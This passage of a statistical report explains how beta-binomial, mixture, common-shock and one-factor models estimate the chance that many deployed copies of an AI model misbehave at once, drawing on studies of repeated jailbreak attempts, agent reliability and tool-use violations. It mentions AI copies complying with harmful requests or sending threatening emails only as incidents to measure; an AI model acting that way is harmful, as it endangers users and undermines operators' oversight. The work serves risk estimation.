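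For a fixed p, the chance of k incidents is the binomial C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying this by the density and integrating over p gives the chance over all contexts. The powers of p combine into p^(k+α−1) and the powers of 1 − p into (1 − p)^(n−k+β−1), so the integral is another beta function:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

Setting n = k = 1 gives the chance that a single copy misbehaves, which is the mean rate:

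μ = α / (α + β)

Setting n = k = 2 gives the chance that two copies both misbehave, which is μ(α + 1)/(α + β + 1). Subtracting μ² and dividing by μ(1 − μ), as in the general definition of the intraclass correlation, leaves

ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The ratio of α to β therefore sets the mean, and their sum sets the correlation. A large sum means p is nearly the same in every context. As the sum grows without limit, the model approaches the independence model.

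In *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, Young-Xu and Chan (2008) fitted the beta-binomial model to 41 groups of patients from studies of antifungal drug safety, with event rates ranging from 0% to 13.89%. They estimated α = 1.24 and β = 34.73, which imply a mean rate of 3.4% and a ρ of about 0.027.

α and β also control the shape of the distribution near 0 and 1. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches 0, so many contexts are almost perfectly safe. When α is above 1, the density falls to zero as p approaches 0. β has the same effect near p = 1. The three distributions below all have a mean of 1%.

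| Distribution of p | ρ | Contexts with p below 0.01% | Contexts with p above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 0.001 | almost none | almost none |
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.0099 | 1% | 0.003% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.091 | 52% | 2.4% |

If α and β are both below 1, the density is high near 0 and 1 and low in between. Zhou and colleagues found this shape when they fitted the model to their programming results, where the median correlation of 0.744 corresponds to an α + β of 0.34.

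Analysts who compare published fits should check how each one defines φ, because different fields use it in opposite ways. *A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion*, an article on ecological data, sets α = μ/φ and β = (1 − μ)/φ, so a larger φ means more clustering. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, use φ for α + β, so a larger φ means less clustering. Beta(1, 99) has a φ of 0.01 under the first definition and 100 under the second.

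### One hundred copies with a mean rate of 1%

Suppose 100 copies share a context, and p follows Beta(1, 99) across contexts. The mean rate is 1% and ρ is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The median p is 0.7%, so the typical context is slightly safer than average.

When α = 1, the tail probability simplifies to a product:

P(K ≥ k) = n/(n + β) × (n − 1)/(n + β − 1) × … × (n − k + 1)/(n + β − k + 1)

Subtracting the product for k + 1 from the product for k gives P(K = k), which confirms the formula. With n = 100 and β = 99, the first three factors are 100/199, 99/198 and 98/197.

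| Incidents among 100 copies | Independence model | Beta-binomial, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.634 | 0.503 |
| At least 2 | 0.264 | 0.251 |
| At least 3 | 0.079 | 0.125 |
| At least 5 | 0.0034 | 0.030 |
| At least 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| At least 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The variance of the count only doubles, from 0.99 to 1.96, while the chance of ten or more incidents rises about 10,000 times. The tail shrinks more slowly in the beta-binomial column because each factor in the product is close to one half. For example, going from at least nine incidents to at least ten multiplies the probability by 91/190, or 0.48. Under independence, an eleventh incident is about 8% as likely as a tenth.

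A normal distribution with the correct mean and variance still underestimates the probability of high counts. The clustered count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so ten incidents is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The normal distribution puts the chance of ten or more incidents at about 6 in 10 billion, which is over a million times too low.

Very few of these large counts come from contexts with an extreme p. Only about one context in 34,000 has a p above 10%. Among contexts where exactly ten copies misbehaved, the average p is 11/200, or 5.5%. A count of ten thus usually comes from a context whose p is several times the average and in which, by chance, more copies misbehaved than that p would predict.

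### Revising the probability within a context

An operator who has already watched some copies in a context can use what happened to predict the rest. Suppose y of the first m copies misbehaved. The chance of this result is proportional to p^y (1 − p)^(m−y), and multiplying it by the beta density gives another beta distribution, with y added to α and m − y added to β. The next copy in the same context therefore misbehaves with probability

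(α + y) / (α + β + m)

Under Beta(1, 99), one observed incident raises the next copy's probability of an incident from 1/100 to 2/101, or about 2%. A second incident in a row raises it to 3/102. Copies without incidents lower the probability slowly, and it takes 100 of them to bring it from 1/100 down to 1/200. The prior carries as much weight as α + β imaginary earlier runs, which is 100 here.

A small change in the probability that any one copy has misbehaved can accompany a large change in the probability that many have. If the first copy an operator checks has misbehaved, the chance that at least ten of the 100 have done so rises from 0.08% to 0.9%. A single incident could therefore justify checking the other copies, even though each is still very likely to be behaving well.

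For any mixing distribution, observing an incident in one copy raises the probability of an incident in the next to μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is 10% in the example with one bad day in ten. The Pólya urn, a scheme in which each incident makes the next more likely, produces exactly the same probabilities as the beta-binomial.

### Fitting by moments and by maximum likelihood

The 50-context data set, with 20 runs per context and 10 incidents, shows how fitting works. The quickest method is to estimate μ and ρ and solve for the parameters:

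α = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

Statisticians call this the method of moments. The mean of 0.01 and the pair-based estimate of ρ, 0.128 before rounding, give α ≈ 0.068 and β ≈ 6.7. The method needs no special software, but it uses only the mean and variance of the counts, and it fails if the estimate of ρ is zero or negative, because ρ is positive for every beta distribution.

Maximum likelihood uses the full set of counts. It finds the α and β that make the observed data most probable, by maximising

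ℓ(α, β) = Σ [log B(yᵢ + α, mᵢ − yᵢ + β) − log B(α, β)]

where context i had yᵢ incidents in mᵢ runs. Any standard optimiser can do this. Contexts may have different numbers of runs, and those with more runs automatically carry more information. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses the same kind of one-stage likelihood for AI evaluations with few attempts per item, where an item that nobody has tested simply contributes nothing.

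For the 50 contexts, maximum likelihood gives α ≈ 0.050 and β ≈ 5.0, so μ is 0.98% and ρ is 0.16. The next table compares the observed counts with each model's predictions.

| Incidents in 20 runs | Contexts observed | Expected, independence model | Expected, fitted beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

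The data are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted beta-binomial as under the best-fitting binomial. But they cannot distinguish between the two beta-binomial fits, because they are only about 10% less probable under the moment estimates than under the maximum-likelihood estimates.

Because α and β describe contexts and do not depend on the number of runs, the analyst can apply them to a deployment of any size. For 100 copies in one context, the chance of ten or more incidents is about 3.2% under both fits. The chance of 50 or more is two to three times as high under the maximum-likelihood fit as under the moment fit. No context in the data had incidents in more than a quarter of its runs, so the data provide little evidence about which estimate is closer to the truth.

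The fitted model also improves the estimates for individual contexts. The worst context had incidents in 25% of its runs, but the updating formula gives a 20% chance of an incident in its next run. For contexts with no incidents in 20 runs, the formula gives 0.2% instead of zero. Each estimate moves towards the overall mean because an extreme result from only 20 runs is partly luck.

The likelihood also gives an interval for ρ. The analyst fixes ρ at a series of values, finds the best-fitting μ for each, and keeps the values of ρ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives an approximate 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.6. Its upper end is far above the bootstrap's 0.20 because the beta distribution allows for contexts worse than any in the sample. The likelihood interval is more conservative at the upper end, but it depends on the beta shape being right.

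### Adding prior information

A Bayesian analyst combines a prior distribution for the parameters with the likelihood. Priors are easier to choose for μ and ρ than for α and β, because earlier tests of similar models can suggest plausible rates and correlations. The analyst then calculates the tail probability for each plausible pair of values and averages the results, giving more weight to pairs that fit the data better. This average reflects uncertainty about the parameters, which a calculation from one best-fitting pair ignores.

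Only four contexts had any incidents, so the prior can matter a great deal. The data are still 31% as probable at ρ = 0.5 as at the best-fitting value. A prior spread evenly over all values of ρ would leave substantial weight near 0.5, but a prior concentrated near 0.05 would remove nearly all of that weight. Analysts should report the tail probability under at least two reasonable priors.

A flat prior over all positive values of α and β does not give a valid posterior distribution. As α and β grow together, the likelihood levels off at its value under the independence model instead of falling to zero, so the total posterior weight is infinite and cannot be scaled to 1.

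### Why contexts without incidents break a two-stage fit

One way to fit the beta distribution is to calculate an incident rate for each context and then fit the distribution to those rates. This treats each observed rate as the true p. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that this two-stage fit can be overconfident when there are few runs per context, because much of the variation between observed rates is sampling noise.

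Rates of zero cause a worse problem. The log-likelihood for a beta distribution fitted to observed rates contains the term

(α − 1) Σ log(yᵢ/mᵢ)

and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. When α is below 1, the multiplier α − 1 is negative, so a single context without incidents makes the whole expression infinite. The fit then has no maximum. In the example, 46 of the 50 contexts have this effect.

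Replacing the zeros with a small number lets the software run, but the estimate of ρ then depends on the number chosen. The two-stage fit to the same 50 contexts gives a ρ of about 0.035 when each zero is replaced with 0.001, about 0.10 with one in a million, and about 0.15 with one in a billion. The zeros can stay in the one-stage likelihood, because a context without incidents contributes the probability of seeing none in its 20 runs, which is a finite number.

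Grouping the rates into bins is another way to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a study of repeated attempts by language models, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) placed every problem with no observed success in the lowest bin and matched the distribution's total probability in that bin to the share of such problems. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested the binned method on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and found that it put too much weight on rates near zero. They replaced it with the one-stage beta-binomial likelihood.

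### Predicting the results of repeated attempts

These two studies are part of a line of research that has tested the model on real language models. Its usual target is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. An attempt plays the part of a copy, and a problem plays the part of a context. If success rates follow a beta distribution, then

pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

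Researchers want to use a few dozen attempts to predict this for thousands. The same calculation applies to safety testing when an attacker can keep asking a model for something harmful and needs the model to comply only once.

On a single problem with success rate p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain why earlier studies had found a much slower decline across whole sets of problems. Attempts quickly solve the easier problems, and the ones that remain have very low success rates. If p follows a beta distribution, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, for instance, cutting that share to a tenth takes 100 times as many attempts.

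They checked this explanation with data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. In most of the distributions, no success rate exceeded some low maximum, such as 0.01 or 0.1, so a good fit needed a third parameter for the upper limit. On simulated data with a known exponent, their binned method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of the results.

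Kazdan and colleagues then compared the binned method with the one-stage beta-binomial method on artificial data. They predicted pass@1,000 for 64 problems from 256 attempts, averaging four per problem. With attempts divided evenly, the mean squared error was 0.030 for the binned method and 0.000017 for the beta-binomial, which correspond to typical errors of about 17 and 0.4 percentage points. This comparison favoured the beta-binomial because the researchers drew the success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. However, the beta-binomial also came closest to the true values on real records with 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%.

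Feng and colleagues applied one-stage fitting to 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share of requests on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Their preferred formula starts from the measured share at 100 attempts and uses the beta-binomial fit only for the rate of increase after that:

predicted share at N = 1 − (1 − measured share at n) × (n/N)^α

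The beta-binomial method had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that assumed each request's observed rate was its true rate. The simpler method treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, so its predictions are too low. In one combination, where the true share was 92.6%, the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the beta-binomial method predicted 89.4%. The beta-binomial method also tended to underestimate.

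The same study used a simulation to compare ways of dividing 10,000 runs among contexts. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which give a mean incident rate of 9%, the estimate of α was most precise with about 10 runs in each of 1,000 contexts, and the estimate of β with about five runs per context. When incidents are rarer, the best design would probably use more runs per context, because few contexts would otherwise produce more than one incident.

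Jiang and colleagues used the beta-binomial to correct another model's predictions of whether language models would solve mathematics questions within a limit on answer length. Their main model uses the question's text to estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds. The beta-binomial layer then adjusts this estimate and allows the true chance to vary around it. With a limit of 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the predicted pass@10 (the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds) was 0.521, and the observed value was 0.514. Without the beta-binomial layer, the single-attempt estimates gave a prediction of 0.901.

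The average error was 0.9 percentage points across six length limits and one to ten attempts. This is the error between averages over 1,387 questions and ten models, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. It also doesn't show how much the variation in p alone contributed, because the extra layer also corrected the average success rate.

### At least one success is different from many at once

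All four studies predict whether at least one attempt succeeds, or how quickly that chance grows. None predicts how often many attempts succeed together, which is what matters for simultaneous incidents. A model can rank high on one measure and low on the other. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest share for all 20 attempts, at 47.5%.

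*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, found a similar reversal with eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and all eight times on none, while an Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 and all eight times on six. For each task, *Bank-World* calculates the fraction of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. When k = 2, this is the pair count used to estimate ρ. Using this fraction to forecast new attempts requires the attempts to be independent once the task is fixed, which the beta-binomial model also assumes.

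Two beta distributions can differ by just as much. With 100 copies, Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.5, 33) both give a 50% chance of at least one incident. The chance of ten or more is 0.08% for Beta(1, 99) and 1.6% for Beta(0.5, 33), 20 times higher. An analyst could not choose between them using only the chance of at least one incident in 100 copies.

Exact values of pass@k for every k up to 100 would determine the whole distribution of the count, but small errors make them useless for this in practice. For example, the chance of exactly ten incidents among 100 copies is a weighted sum of the chances of no incident among 90, 91 and so on up to 100 copies. The weights alternate in sign and are as large as 4 × 10¹⁵, so an error of one percentage point in any of these chances would overwhelm the answer.

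The two quantities also depend on different contexts. With many attempts, pass@k depends mostly on problems with success rates close to zero, since the attempts will almost certainly solve the rest. Large simultaneous incidents come mostly from the contexts with the highest rates. A fit can therefore be good enough for predicting pass@k but poor for predicting large simultaneous incidents. Feng and colleagues tested whether a beta distribution described their data, and 9 of the 12 combinations passed. Some of the other three had too many requests with rates near 0 or 1. Even so, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were within 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points of the truth in the two combinations that clearly failed.

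The best way to allocate extra runs also differs. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, which improves their estimate of the rates near zero. An evaluator concerned about large incidents should usually run more copies in the contexts that have already produced incidents. The one-stage likelihood remains valid in both cases, because the choice of the next run depends only on results already in the data. The evaluator must still draw the original contexts at random and include all of them in the fit.

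Researchers could test the model's upper tail on the records that Kazdan and colleagues used, which contain 10,000 attempts per problem. An analyst could fit the model to 20 attempts at each problem, predict how often at least ten of 100 further attempts would succeed, and compare the prediction with the remaining attempts.

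## Mixture and random-effects models, and when to choose them

The beta-binomial describes how much p varies between contexts, but not why. Analysts often have some idea why, because they suspect a particular trigger, have prompts that belong to a few scenarios, or worry that a single fault could affect every copy at once. Other models can include this information in the mixing distribution, while still assuming that copies within a given context are independent.

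### Ordinary and dangerous contexts

A finite mixture model divides contexts into a few classes, each with its own fixed rate. With two classes, a share w of contexts is dangerous and has rate p₁, and the rest are ordinary and have a lower rate p₀:

P(K = k) = (1 − w) Bin(k; n, p₀) + w Bin(k; n, p₁)

Here Bin(k; n, p) is the binomial probability of k incidents among n copies. The mean rate is μ = (1 − w)p₀ + wp₁, and the variance of p is w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)², so

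ρ = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)² / [μ(1 − μ)]

The analyst does not need to know in advance which contexts are dangerous. The usual fitting method, expectation-maximisation, starts from guesses for the three parameters and calculates how likely each context is to be dangerous, given its count. It then re-estimates the parameters using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

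For the 50 contexts with 20 runs each, this puts the share of dangerous contexts at 4.4%, with an incident rate of about 18% in dangerous contexts and 0.19% in ordinary ones. The mean incident rate is 1% and ρ is 0.14. Under this fit, a context with three incidents is almost certainly dangerous, a context with one incident has a 9% chance of being dangerous, and a context with none has a chance below 0.1%.

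The data are about twice as probable under this mixture as under the fitted beta-binomial. This is weak evidence for the mixture, because it has an extra parameter. But the models differ most on very large counts. Under the mixture, no context has a rate above 18%, so 50 incidents among 100 copies are practically impossible, while the beta-binomial allows for contexts with higher rates than any in the sample. A mixture therefore understates the largest events when dangerous contexts differ among themselves, or when the study missed the worst kind of context.

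A model with r classes has r rates and r − 1 free weights, so it needs at least 2r − 1 runs per context, or three runs for two classes. In practice, the number of dangerous contexts in the sample limits the number of classes more tightly, and the four contexts with incidents here are too few to support a third class. The usual chi-squared approximation fails when an analyst tests whether one more class improves the fit. A safer test is to simulate many data sets from the smaller model, fit both models to each, and check how often chance alone produces as large an improvement.

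Setting p₀ to zero gives the zero-inflated binomial, in which incidents never happen in a share π of contexts:

P(K = 0) = π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^n

P(K = k) = (1 − π) Bin(k; n, p) for k ≥ 1

The example of ten copies with one bad day in ten is this model with π = 0.9 and p = 0.1. When fitted to the 50 contexts, the model puts 8.8% of them in the vulnerable group, with a rate of 11%. This group is larger and has a lower rate than the dangerous class in the two-class fit because the two contexts with a single incident must now belong to it.

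Zero inflation makes sense when something prevents the incident. For example, a copy with no email tool cannot send a threatening email. Observing no incidents in 20 runs does not establish this, since a context with a true rate of 14% would produce that result about one time in 20. A large number of zeros does not require a zero class either, since the fitted beta-binomial already predicted the right number of contexts without incidents. An analyst who adds a zero class anyway may describe untested contexts as permanently safe.

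### Common shocks

Nuclear engineers have long dealt with redundant parts that fail together. Their simplest model is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits each part's failure rate λ into an independent rate and a common-cause rate:

λ = λ_ind + λ_common, with beta factor b = λ_common / λ

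When a common-cause event occurs, every part in the group fails. (The letter b avoids confusion with the β of the beta distribution.)

For copies of a model, the equivalent is a shock that occurs in a share c of time windows and makes all n copies misbehave. In other windows each copy misbehaves independently with probability q. The mean rate is μ = c + (1 − c)q, and b is c/μ. Because p is 1 during a shock and q otherwise, the general formula for the intraclass correlation reduces to

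ρ = b(1 − q)

The beta factor and the correlation are therefore nearly equal when incidents are rare. With a mean rate of 1% and a beta factor of 5%, all 100 copies misbehave together in one of every 2,000 windows, or about once every five and a half years if a window is a day.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives generic beta factors of about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher values for components that share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of one model usually share all three, so using a value from the 1% to 10% range would be hard to defend. Engineers often set the beta factor with a checklist instead of data. The checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has 37 questions, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary and its questions ambiguous.

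The binomial failure rate model, which William Vesely proposed in 1977, relaxes the assumption that a shock affects everything. Shocks arrive at random at rate ν, and each part fails in a shock with probability p, independently of the others. A part's total failure rate is then λ_ind + pν.

One of Rausand and Lundteigen's worked examples has three identical parts, an average of one shock per 100,000 hours, and a 20% chance that a given part fails in a shock. All three parts fail in 0.8% of shocks, and at least two fail in 10.4%. A beta-factor model with the same shock-related failure rate per part would have a fifth as many shocks, but each would disable all three parts. It would overstate the rate of triple failures from shocks by a factor of 25, and the rate of double or triple failures by a factor of nearly two. Similarly, if most shared causes make misbehaviour by copies more likely but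 not certain, the beta-factor model overstates how often all the copies fail together. It is also wrong about intermediate counts, since it attributes a count of 30 out of 100 to chance.

Estimating ν requires records of shocks that caused no failure. In the three-part example, 51% of shocks leave every part working, and an operator who logs only failures would miss them. Missed shocks are less of a problem in a large fleet, unless each copy is very unlikely to fail. With 100 copies, a shock that gives each an 18% chance of misbehaving almost always causes at least one failure, but a shock that gives each a 1% chance would cause none 37% of the time.

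Corwin Atwood combined both kinds of shock in 1986. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024) lists the four parameters of the model: the rates of lethal and non-lethal shocks, the chance that a part fails in a non-lethal shock, and the independent failure rate. For incident counts in a fixed window it becomes a three-class mixture:

P(K = k) = c·1[k = n] + s·Bin(k; n, p_s) + (1 − c − s)·Bin(k; n, q)

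The term 1[k = n] equals 1 when all copies misbehave and 0 otherwise. The share of windows with a non-lethal shock is s, and each copy misbehaves with probability p_s during such a shock.

Estimating c is the main difficulty. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how failures divide between single and multiple events. The same will be true of AI deployments. If a year of daily counts contains no total failure, the 95% upper limit for c is about 0.8% per day. Shocks that rare could account for most of a 1% mean rate without appearing in the data.

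### One hidden factor behind every copy

Banks often use the one-factor model to estimate the probability that many borrowers default in the same year. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) recounts that Oldrich Vasicek developed the model in 1987 from Robert Merton's work on option pricing. In Merton's account, a firm defaults when the value of its assets falls too low.

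Applied to copies, the model gives each copy i an unobserved score:

Yᵢ = √r F + √(1 − r) εᵢ

All copies in the context share the factor F, and εᵢ belongs to copy i alone. Both have a standard normal distribution. Copy i misbehaves if its score falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At a mean rate of 1%, the threshold is −2.33. The latent correlation, r, is the correlation between the scores of two copies.

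Once F takes a value f, the copies are independent, and each misbehaves with probability

p(f) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(μ) − √r f] / √(1 − r) )

The probability of k incidents is the binomial probability at rate p(f), averaged over the normal distribution of f. With μ = 1% and r = 0.52, the rate in the median context (f = 0) is 0.04%. The rate is about 10% or higher in one context in 44 (f ≤ −2), and about 41% or higher in one in 740 (f ≤ −3).

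Analysts also call this a probit-normal model. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (Mori, 2026) shows that drawing a normal variable y and setting p = Φ(y) produces exactly the same distribution of counts, so the hidden factor can stand for anything that changes the rate. On Moody's annual default counts for 1920 to 2023, the model fitted better than two models of defaults spreading between firms, when each model was used on its own.

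Lenders with thousands of loans often use the limit of infinitely many borrowers, in which the share that defaults equals p(f). *Statistical moments, risk weighting and percentiles of a loss distribution* (2026) extends the results to finite portfolios. An analyst with 100 copies and a mean rate of 1% should average the binomial probabilities instead of using the limit, because chance variation within a context is too large to ignore.

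### Why the latent correlation is larger

The latent correlation r differs from the intraclass correlation ρ. In Mori's fit to all rated firms, r is 0.136 and ρ, the correlation between actual defaults, is 0.015, about a ninth as large. Statisticians call r the tetrachoric correlation when they estimate it from a two-by-two table of yes-or-no outcomes, a method Karl Pearson published in 1900.

The threshold explains why ρ is much smaller than r. Suppose r is 0.52 and one copy has misbehaved. Its score must be below −2.33, and scores in that range average −2.67. The expected score of a second copy in the same context is 0.52 times that, or −1.39, which is much worse than usual but still above the threshold. The second copy therefore has only about a 14% chance of misbehaving, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.13, the value in the running example.

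The relation also depends on the mean rate. The same latent correlation of 0.52 gives the following values of ρ:

| Mean rate | ρ between yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 |

If better training moves the threshold and cuts the mean rate from 1% to 0.1%, ρ falls by more than half, even though the copies depend on the shared factor as strongly as before. A fall in ρ therefore does not by itself show that the shared cause has weakened.

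Confusing the two correlations causes large errors. For 100 copies, the correct design effect with ρ = 0.13 is about 14, but putting the latent correlation of 0.52 into the formula gives 52. The opposite mistake, entering 0.13 as the latent correlation in credit-risk software, gives a ρ of 0.013 and a design effect of 2.3.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) applies the one-factor equation to the errors of different language models that vote on true-or-false questions. The paper shows that if every pair of models has the same latent correlation, adding models cannot push the error rate of the best possible combination below a fixed floor. For models that are right 80% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula gives a floor of about 12%. The floor exists because most models are wrong on questions where the shared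 factor is bad enough, however many models vote.

A single normal factor with a constant correlation is a strong assumption. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) cites evidence that correlations between firms' assets rise in downturns, and warns that a constant value can hide clustering when it matters most. The correlation between AI copies could also vary if, for example, a faulty tool dominated their behaviour on bad days and had little influence on other days. Using only one factor is also a limitation if coding tasks and customer-service tasks have different triggers. Two copies on the same kind of task are then more alike than two copies on different kinds, and a single r describes neither case.

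### Logistic models with known features of the context

When the analyst knows something about each context, a logistic random-effects model can use it. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. For context j, the model is

logit(pⱼ) = γ₀ + γ₁xⱼ + uⱼ

where xⱼ is a known feature, or covariate, such as whether the copies have internet access, and uⱼ is a random effect for everything else about the context. The random effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

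*Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that use tools, shows how much a covariate can matter. The odds of a violation were 11.5 times as high with a neutral prompt as with an ethical one. A violation rate of 1% with the ethical prompt would therefore correspond to about 10% with the neutral one. An operator who knows which prompt all the copies will receive should use the rate for that prompt. If the prompt will change from window to window, the calculation must include that variation too.

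In a model with no covariates, the intercept γ₀ gives the incident rate in the median context, where u = 0, and is easily misread as giving the average rate. If γ₀ is −4.6 and σ is 2, the median rate is 1%. The rate is 6.9% one standard deviation above the median and 0.14% one standard deviation below it. Because the increase is nearly six points and the decrease is less than one, the average is above 1%. Averaged over the whole normal distribution, the rate is 4.4%, so the expected number of incidents among 100 copies is 4.4.

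For a mean of 1% with the same σ, the intercept must be about −6.4, which gives the median context a probability of 0.17%. The correlation ρ is then 0.11. Software often reports a different intraclass correlation for these models, σ²/(σ² + π²/3), which is 0.55 here. This is a latent correlation that assumes the part specific to each copy follows a logistic distribution.

The average of a logit-normal distribution has no simple exact formula, so analysts calculate it numerically or draw many values of u and average the resulting probabilities. For the probit version, Mori gives the exact average as Φ(m/√(1 + σ²)), where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the normal distribution. If the median rate is 1% and σ = 1 on the probit scale, the average rate is 5%.

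The difference between median and mean is small when σ is small and the rate is moderate. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) models whether conversations with an AI succeed, using covariates such as the user's skill and the number of turns, with a random effect for subject area. The intercept of 2.087 corresponds to a success rate of 89% in the median subject area, and with σ at 0.475 the average over subject areas is about 88%. Confusing the median with the mean matters most when misbehaviour is rare and varies greatly between contexts.

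Another approach, generalised estimating equations, estimates the average rate directly and adjusts its uncertainty for clustering. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses this approach with prompts as clusters and estimates a within-prompt correlation of 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones. The responses differ in language, prompt wording and model, so these correlations are not estimates of ρ for copies of one model. The method specifies only the mean and the correlation, which are not enough to calculate the chance of a large count.

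### Several levels of grouping

Random effects can represent more than one level of grouping. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) organises tests into scenarios, task instances within each scenario, and repeated runs of each instance. Effects are nested when each prompt belongs to one scenario, as here:

logit(p) = γ₀ + s_scenario + t_prompt

Suppose the scenario effect has variance 1 and the prompt effect has variance 3. Two copies on the same prompt share both effects, so their latent correlation is 4/(4 + 3.29), or 0.55. Two copies on different prompts from one scenario share only the scenario effect, so their latent correlation is 1/(4 + 3.29), or 0.14. A single fitted model thus covers both a fleet that works from one prompt and a fleet whose prompts share only a scenario.

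Effects are crossed when the groupings cut across each other, as when an evaluator runs every prompt with every set of tools. The model then includes a prompt effect and a tool effect, so outcomes from runs with the same tools are correlated even when the prompts differ. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes random effects for both participants and test items. Removing either one made the fit much worse.

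Leaving out a level of clustering makes results look more certain than they are. For tests of agents that operate computers, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends a bootstrap that resamples scenarios first, then environment settings within each scenario, then individual runs.

A covariate's effect may also differ between groups. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to moral verdicts and found almost no effect of the language a story was written in. Some AI models were harsher on stories in Chinese and others were more lenient, so the shifts cancelled out. The regression gave each AI model its own baseline but used one language effect for all of them. Adding a random slope, which gives each AI model its own language effect, would allow for these differences.

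### Sharing information between sparse contexts

A random-effects model estimates each context's rate partly from the other contexts, an approach called partial pooling. This is a compromise between estimating each context's rate separately, which relies on very few runs, and giving all contexts the same rate, which ignores their differences.

The beta-binomial already did this for the 50 contexts, lowering the estimate for the worst one from 25% to 20%. A logit-normal distribution with an intercept of −6.4 and σ = 2, which has a mean of 1%, lowers it to 19%. It also moves contexts with one incident from 5% to 2.4%, and those with none from zero to 0.4%. The adjustment is proportionally larger for contexts with one incident than for the worst one because a single incident is weaker evidence of a high rate.

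*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The framework is Bayesian, so σ also has a prior distribution, and the data determine how strongly to pool. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated accuracies of 47% and 84%. The simple average over all answers is about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate is about midway between the two accuracies. Neither figure is the rate to expect in deployment unless real tasks divide between the domains in the same way.

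Their third example is closer to incident data. They ran four AI models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of AI agents, with about ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. They compared binomial and beta-binomial regressions with the same predictors, including the AI model, the task's difficulty and the amount of reasoning. The beta-binomial regression scored better on a criterion that estimates predictive accuracy on new data. It sets the average rate with a logistic equation and lets the actual rate vary around that average, so it suits data where known covariates leave a lot of variation unexplained.

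Priors on σ need particular care when incidents are rare. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains concentrates around 0.1 on the logit scale, but thousands of answers were enough to override it. With a median rate of 1%, a standard deviation of 0.1 would put almost every context between 0.8% and 1.2%, and 20 runs per context might not be enough to correct this. The estimates for dangerous contexts would then move much too close to the average, and the calculated chance of a large incident would be far too low.

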